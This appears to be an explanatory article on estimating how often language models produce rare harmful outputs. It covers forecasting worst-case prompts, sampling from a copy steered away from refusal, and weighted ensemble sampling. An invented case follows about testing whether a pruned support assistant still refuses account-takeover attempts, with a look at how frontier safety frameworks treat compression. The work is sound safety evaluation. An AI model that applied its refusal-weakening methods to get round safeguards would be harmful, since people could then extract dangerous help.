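Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small set of real prompts to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Each tenfold increase multiplies its exponent by the same factor, as in this invented example where the factor is two thirds:

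| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest-scoring prompts. They tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, not of any harmful answer. The method also assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones, but they note that attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model.

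Angell and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities for whole answers. They gave five models the same 313 harmful requests, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times with sampling. A separate model classified the answers as harmful or not.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
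| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. If it made this mistake on one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. For Olmo, the error rate must have been lower than that, but even one in 50,000 would account for all of Olmo's 17.9%.

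Importance sampling can avoid the need to draw 10,000 answers per request. It samples from a copy of the model whose internal representations have been pushed away from refusal, which makes harmful answers more common, and then corrects the estimate for that change. The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, which anyone who prunes a model has.

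Importance sampling becomes unreliable if the altered copy seldom produces some failures that the real model produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the few such failures in the sample then receive enormous weights, so the estimate can swing widely or collapse. This could easily happen with a pruned model. For example, a copy altered to refuse less would help little in estimating how often the model misstates a medicine's dose.

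Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this problem by sampling only from the model under study. Their method generates many answers in parallel and pauses periodically to group the unfinished ones by their internal representations. It copies answers in sparse groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the answers' weights so the final estimate is correct on average.

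One method for estimating the probability of rare outputs was tested on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With 14,336 samples, the best version of the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, but the standard deviation of a single estimate was still 1.6 times the probability being estimated. The reference probability came from about a million ordinary samples, so it is based on only about 13 toxic stories.

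Weighted ensemble sampling has a more practical advantage when the definition of failure changes. When the researchers widened their definition of toxicity and reused the old samples, its estimates of the new probability were off by at most 14%, while two methods based on altered sampling, including that of Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low. A developer may well need to widen the definition after pruning, because the first outputs can include a failure nobody listed, such as a story in Chinese that repeats one character thousands of times.

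## Deciding whether a pruned model can be released

Tests give a developer counts of changed answers and bounds on failure rates. To decide whether to release the model, the developer also has to say how much loss is too much. In an invented example, a broadband company runs its support assistant on a mixture-of-experts model about the size of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 128 experts per layer. The company draws 5,000 conversations at random from its logs, scores the experts with REAP and deletes the lowest-scoring quarter, 32 in each layer. This shrinks the model from about 61 gigabytes to about 47.

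The assistant handles 200,000 requests a month. About 1,000 are in Welsh, and about 200 are attempts to get into another customer's account, often worded to persuade the assistant not to refuse. The usage sample therefore contained only about 25 Welsh conversations and five takeover attempts.

### Setting the limits before testing

The company first lists the capabilities that must not get much worse and sets the largest loss it will accept in each, called the non-inferiority margin. The term comes from medical trials that check whether a cheaper or gentler treatment is nearly as good as the standard one.

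| Capability | Requests per month | Margin | Extra failures per month at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support in English | 198,800 | 2 points | about 4,000 |
| Support in Welsh | 1,000 | 5 points | 50 |
| Refusing account takeovers | 200 | 2 points | 4 |

The company accepts thousands of extra failures on billing questions but only four on account takeovers, because a customer who gets a wrong answer about a bill usually just has to ask again, while one whose account is taken over can lose it. The company has to make this judgement itself, since it can't be derived statistically. The Welsh margin is wider mainly because the company can produce only 400 Welsh test prompts, too few to check a tighter one. Welsh-speaking customers might reasonably object to a looser standard set for that reason.

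The company has to set the margins, meaning the largest losses it will accept, before it sees any results. Otherwise, after seeing a loss of three points, it could easily persuade itself that a loss of four had always been acceptable.

A margin only limits how much worse the pruned model is than the original. If the original already helped with 10% of takeover attempts, a pruned model that helped with 12% would be just within the margin, so the company also needs an absolute limit. If the company prunes again, it should compare the new model with the unpruned original. Otherwise the model could get another two points worse with each round, which medical statisticians call biocreep.

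### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

A non-significant result from McNemar's test means only that the test did not detect a loss, and small tests seldom detect one. A test with five prompts can never reach significance at the usual 0.05 level, because even if the original model refuses all five and the pruned model refuses none, the two-sided *p* is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. If a company releases every model that shows no significant loss, it can make release more likely by testing fewer prompts.

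In a very large test, even a small loss can be statistically significant. If a pruned model lost 1,100 correct answers and gained 900 across 200,000 prompts, the difference would be highly significant, but accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The company assumes that the loss is at least as large as the margin until the data rule this out. If *b* is the number of prompts that only the original model handles correctly, *c* the number that only the pruned model does, and *n* the total, then

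loss = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The range within 1.96 standard errors of the measured loss is an approximate 95% interval for the true loss. The capability passes if the whole interval is below the margin and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the margin is inside the interval, the result is undecided. The company's first round of tests might look like this:

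| Capability | Prompts | Only original correct | Only pruned correct | Loss (95% interval), points | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English support | 2,000 | 50 | 40 | 0.5 (−0.4 to 1.4) | 2 | Pass |
| Welsh support | 400 | 70 | 10 | 15.0 (10.9 to 19.1) | 5 | Fail |
| Refusing takeovers | 300 | 9 | 4 | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.0) | 2 | Undecided |

McNemar's test gives the refusal result a *p* of 0.27, so a company looking only for significant differences would approve the pruned model. Yet the data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of four points, which would mean eight more successful attempts a month.

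More prompts can settle an undecided result. If *r* is the share of prompts on which the two models differ and *M* is the margin as a fraction, the number needed is roughly

*n* ≈ *r* (2.8 / *M*)²

This gives the capability an 80% chance of passing if pruning has made it neither better nor worse. With *r* at 13 in 300 and *M* at 0.02, the company needs about 850 prompts. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

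Requiring every capability to pass removes the need for a Bonferroni correction. If the true loss in Welsh is beyond its margin, the company can release the model only if the Welsh test passes by mistake. The chance of that is at most about 2.5%, however many other capabilities the company tests. But the rule also makes the company more likely to reject a good model. If 20 capabilities each have an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all 20 pass only about 1% of the time. If the company requires many capabilities to pass, it therefore needs a larger test for each one.

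### Responses to a failure

Any repair that changes the model's weights creates a new model, so the tests that the old model passed must be run again. The company should therefore deal with the problem in Welsh before it pays for more refusal tests.

The easiest response is to add Welsh conversations to the usage sample and prune the original model again. This should help with Welsh, as Lithuanian samples helped with Lithuanian in experiments by Rasymas and Kvedaras. But the company still has to delete 32 experts per layer, so it will delete some that it kept the first time. These may include experts needed for a capability the company does not test.

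The company could also exempt certain experts from deletion. If it protects the ten experts per layer used most for Welsh, it has to choose the 32 deletions from the other 118, which raises an unprotected expert's average chance of deletion only from 25% to 27%. It can't do this for many capabilities, because protecting ten different experts for each of ten capabilities would leave 28 unprotected experts per layer, fewer than the 32 it has to delete.

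Experiments on choosing which parts of a model to keep in order to protect a capability have had mixed results. Martin and colleagues deleted half the experts with little harm to translation, but they accepted the loss of other capabilities, which the company needs as well as Welsh. In models without experts, Chhabra and Khalili preserved most of the resistance to adversarial requests by including refusals in the usage sample. Engmann and colleagues found that average measures of use did not reliably identify the more important experts, so keeping the experts used most on Welsh text may not preserve the model's Welsh.

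Pruning less is simple but shrinks the model less. Deleting 16 experts per layer would leave a model of about 54 gigabytes. It might not improve the model's Welsh much either, because pruning still removes the lowest-scoring experts first, and those could be the ones the model needs for Welsh.

Recovery training on Welsh examples takes computing time, and someone has to collect or check the examples. The computing may be cheap, as Cyronius spent about $53 on it for a model of similar size. The company would then have to repeat all its tests, since training can weaken other skills.

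Sending Welsh requests to the original model restores the capability completely, but whether pruning still saves memory depends on the size of the service. A company that runs ten copies of the model needs 610 gigabytes of GPU memory with the original and 470 with the pruned model. Nine pruned copies and one original need 484, which keeps most of the memory saving. A company that runs a single copy would need 108 gigabytes to run both models, compared with 61 for the original alone.

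Finally, the company could declare that the assistant does not support Welsh. This adds no computing costs, but the company has to enforce the limit, because customers will not read the documentation before they write. Passing all 1,000 Welsh requests a month to staff at £4 each would cost £4,000 a month. A developer who publishes a model's weights can only state the intended scope and hope that users respect it.

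### The second round

Suppose the company raises the Welsh share of its usage sample to 10%, adds the original model's refusals of takeover attempts, and prunes again. It tests the new model on new prompts, because a model chosen for its score on the old ones may have scored well partly by luck.

| Capability | Prompts | Only original correct | Only pruned correct | Loss (95% interval), points | Margin | Result |
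|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English support | 2,000 | 56 | 44 | 0.6 (−0.4 to 1.6) | 2 | Pass |
| Welsh support | 400 | 34 | 10 | 6.0 (2.8 to 9.2) | 5 | Undecided |
| Refusing takeovers | 1,200 | 30 | 24 | 0.5 (−0.7 to 1.7) | 2 | Pass |

Each round gives an unacceptable model another chance to pass by mistake, so with two rounds the total chance is at most about 5%.

The measured loss in Welsh is still above the margin, so further tests would more likely confirm a failure than produce a pass. The company, which runs ten copies of the model, decides to release the pruned version but keep a copy of the original for Welsh requests. If its language detector misses 5% of those requests, the expected loss over all Welsh requests is 5% of 6.0, or 0.3 points.

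### After the release decision

Before customers see the pruned model's answers, the company can run both models on live traffic. The original answers the customer, while the pruned model answers the same request in the background. In a month, this produces about 200,000 pairs of answers, about 200 of which concern takeover attempts. The company pays to run a second model and has to stop it from taking real actions, such as issuing refunds. The comparison works only one reply at a time, because the customer's next message responds to what the original wrote.

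In a staged release, the company then moves a small share of customers to the pruned model and gradually increases that share. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's guide for AI developers, gives other examples of staging. A developer can limit access to vetted users, widen access as monitoring results come in, or initially withhold the weights from public download.

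The early stages of a staged rollout mostly catch common failures. At 1% of traffic, the pruned model would receive about 467 requests in a week, with a 63% chance that none would be a takeover attempt.

Monitoring remains slow even at full traffic. Suppose the original model helped with 3% of account takeover attempts, or six a month, and the pruned model helps with 5%, or ten a month. Even if the company recognised every case and knew the old rate exactly, it would need about three and a half months for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Successful attackers don't report the assistant's help, and if only one case in ten came to light, the company would need almost three years.

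Overall satisfaction scores are no better. If the company had released the first pruned model, the 15-point loss in Welsh would have lowered the assistant's overall success rate by only 0.075 points.

The company can detect a broken language detector or a faulty software update sooner by sending its Welsh and takeover prompts through the live service every night. These tests would not reveal the loss of a capability that the company never listed. For problems that nobody anticipated, Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and support for outside researchers.

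If monitoring reveals a serious loss, the company can return to the original model, provided it has kept the weights, settings and compatible software. Storing 61 gigabytes on disk costs little. Running ten original copies again would take another 126 gigabytes of GPU memory, which the company must be able to get quickly. Developers who have published a pruned model cannot roll it back this way, because other people keep the copies they have downloaded.

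### Whether any rule requires new tests

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code is voluntary and meant to help companies comply with the AI Act. The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

In that chapter, Samwald and colleagues ask these companies to update their risk report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe their case for its safety no longer holds, such as a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities. If the company made the change deliberately, it has to complete a full risk assessment before releasing the model. This wording covers losses as well as gains, so it would apply if a company knew pruning had substantially weakened refusals. But a company that has run only ordinary benchmarks may have no grounds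 to believe anything has changed. The chapter also requires lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. Companies define these points themselves and could include pruning.

Another provision relaxes some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed. One condition is that the new model must not score more than slightly higher on relevant benchmarks. Pruning usually lowers scores, so a damaged model could easily meet this condition. Another condition is that the company must know of no difference, including in safety mitigations, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. The company must also allow for measurement error. But it could meet this condition simply because it had never tested the pruned model's refusals.

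OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on capability gains. It covers updated or distilled models if their capability has increased unexpectedly and significantly. Under a footnote, models distilled, fine-tuned or quantized from one below the "High" risk threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their capability has risen significantly. The footnote does not mention pruning.

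OpenAI's framework requires a model at the High threshold to have effective safeguards before deployment. These may include refusals that withstand adversarial prompts, and OpenAI commits to reviewing safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working. Weakened refusals in a pruned version of such a model would therefore matter, but the framework does not explicitly require new refusal tests after compression.

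OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU, similarly combines tests for new levels of risk with an assessment of safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the older framework, although OpenAI still applied it to a new model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

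Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a new capability assessment for a later version of a model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the gain could undermine the earlier case for its safety. A pruned model would rarely meet these conditions. Google DeepMind also tests the safeguards of models that have reached a dangerous capability level, for example by measuring refusal rates and resistance to adversarial prompts, but the conditions for reassessing a later version refer only to gains.

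Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a separate risk analysis when the company publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A pruned model would not normally trigger this requirement, but the next regular risk report would cover it, since these reports appear every three to six months and include all publicly deployed models. Anthropic also commits either to maintain the safeguards described in its reports or to report noteworthy changes. This commitment covers lost safeguards, but the report may appear months after the release. Some of these safeguards, such as classifiers that screen for dangerous content, are separate from the main model, so pruning it would not remove them.

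All of these texts focus on severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and on the companies that develop the most advanced models. None of them would require the broadband company to check whether its assistant can still answer in Welsh.
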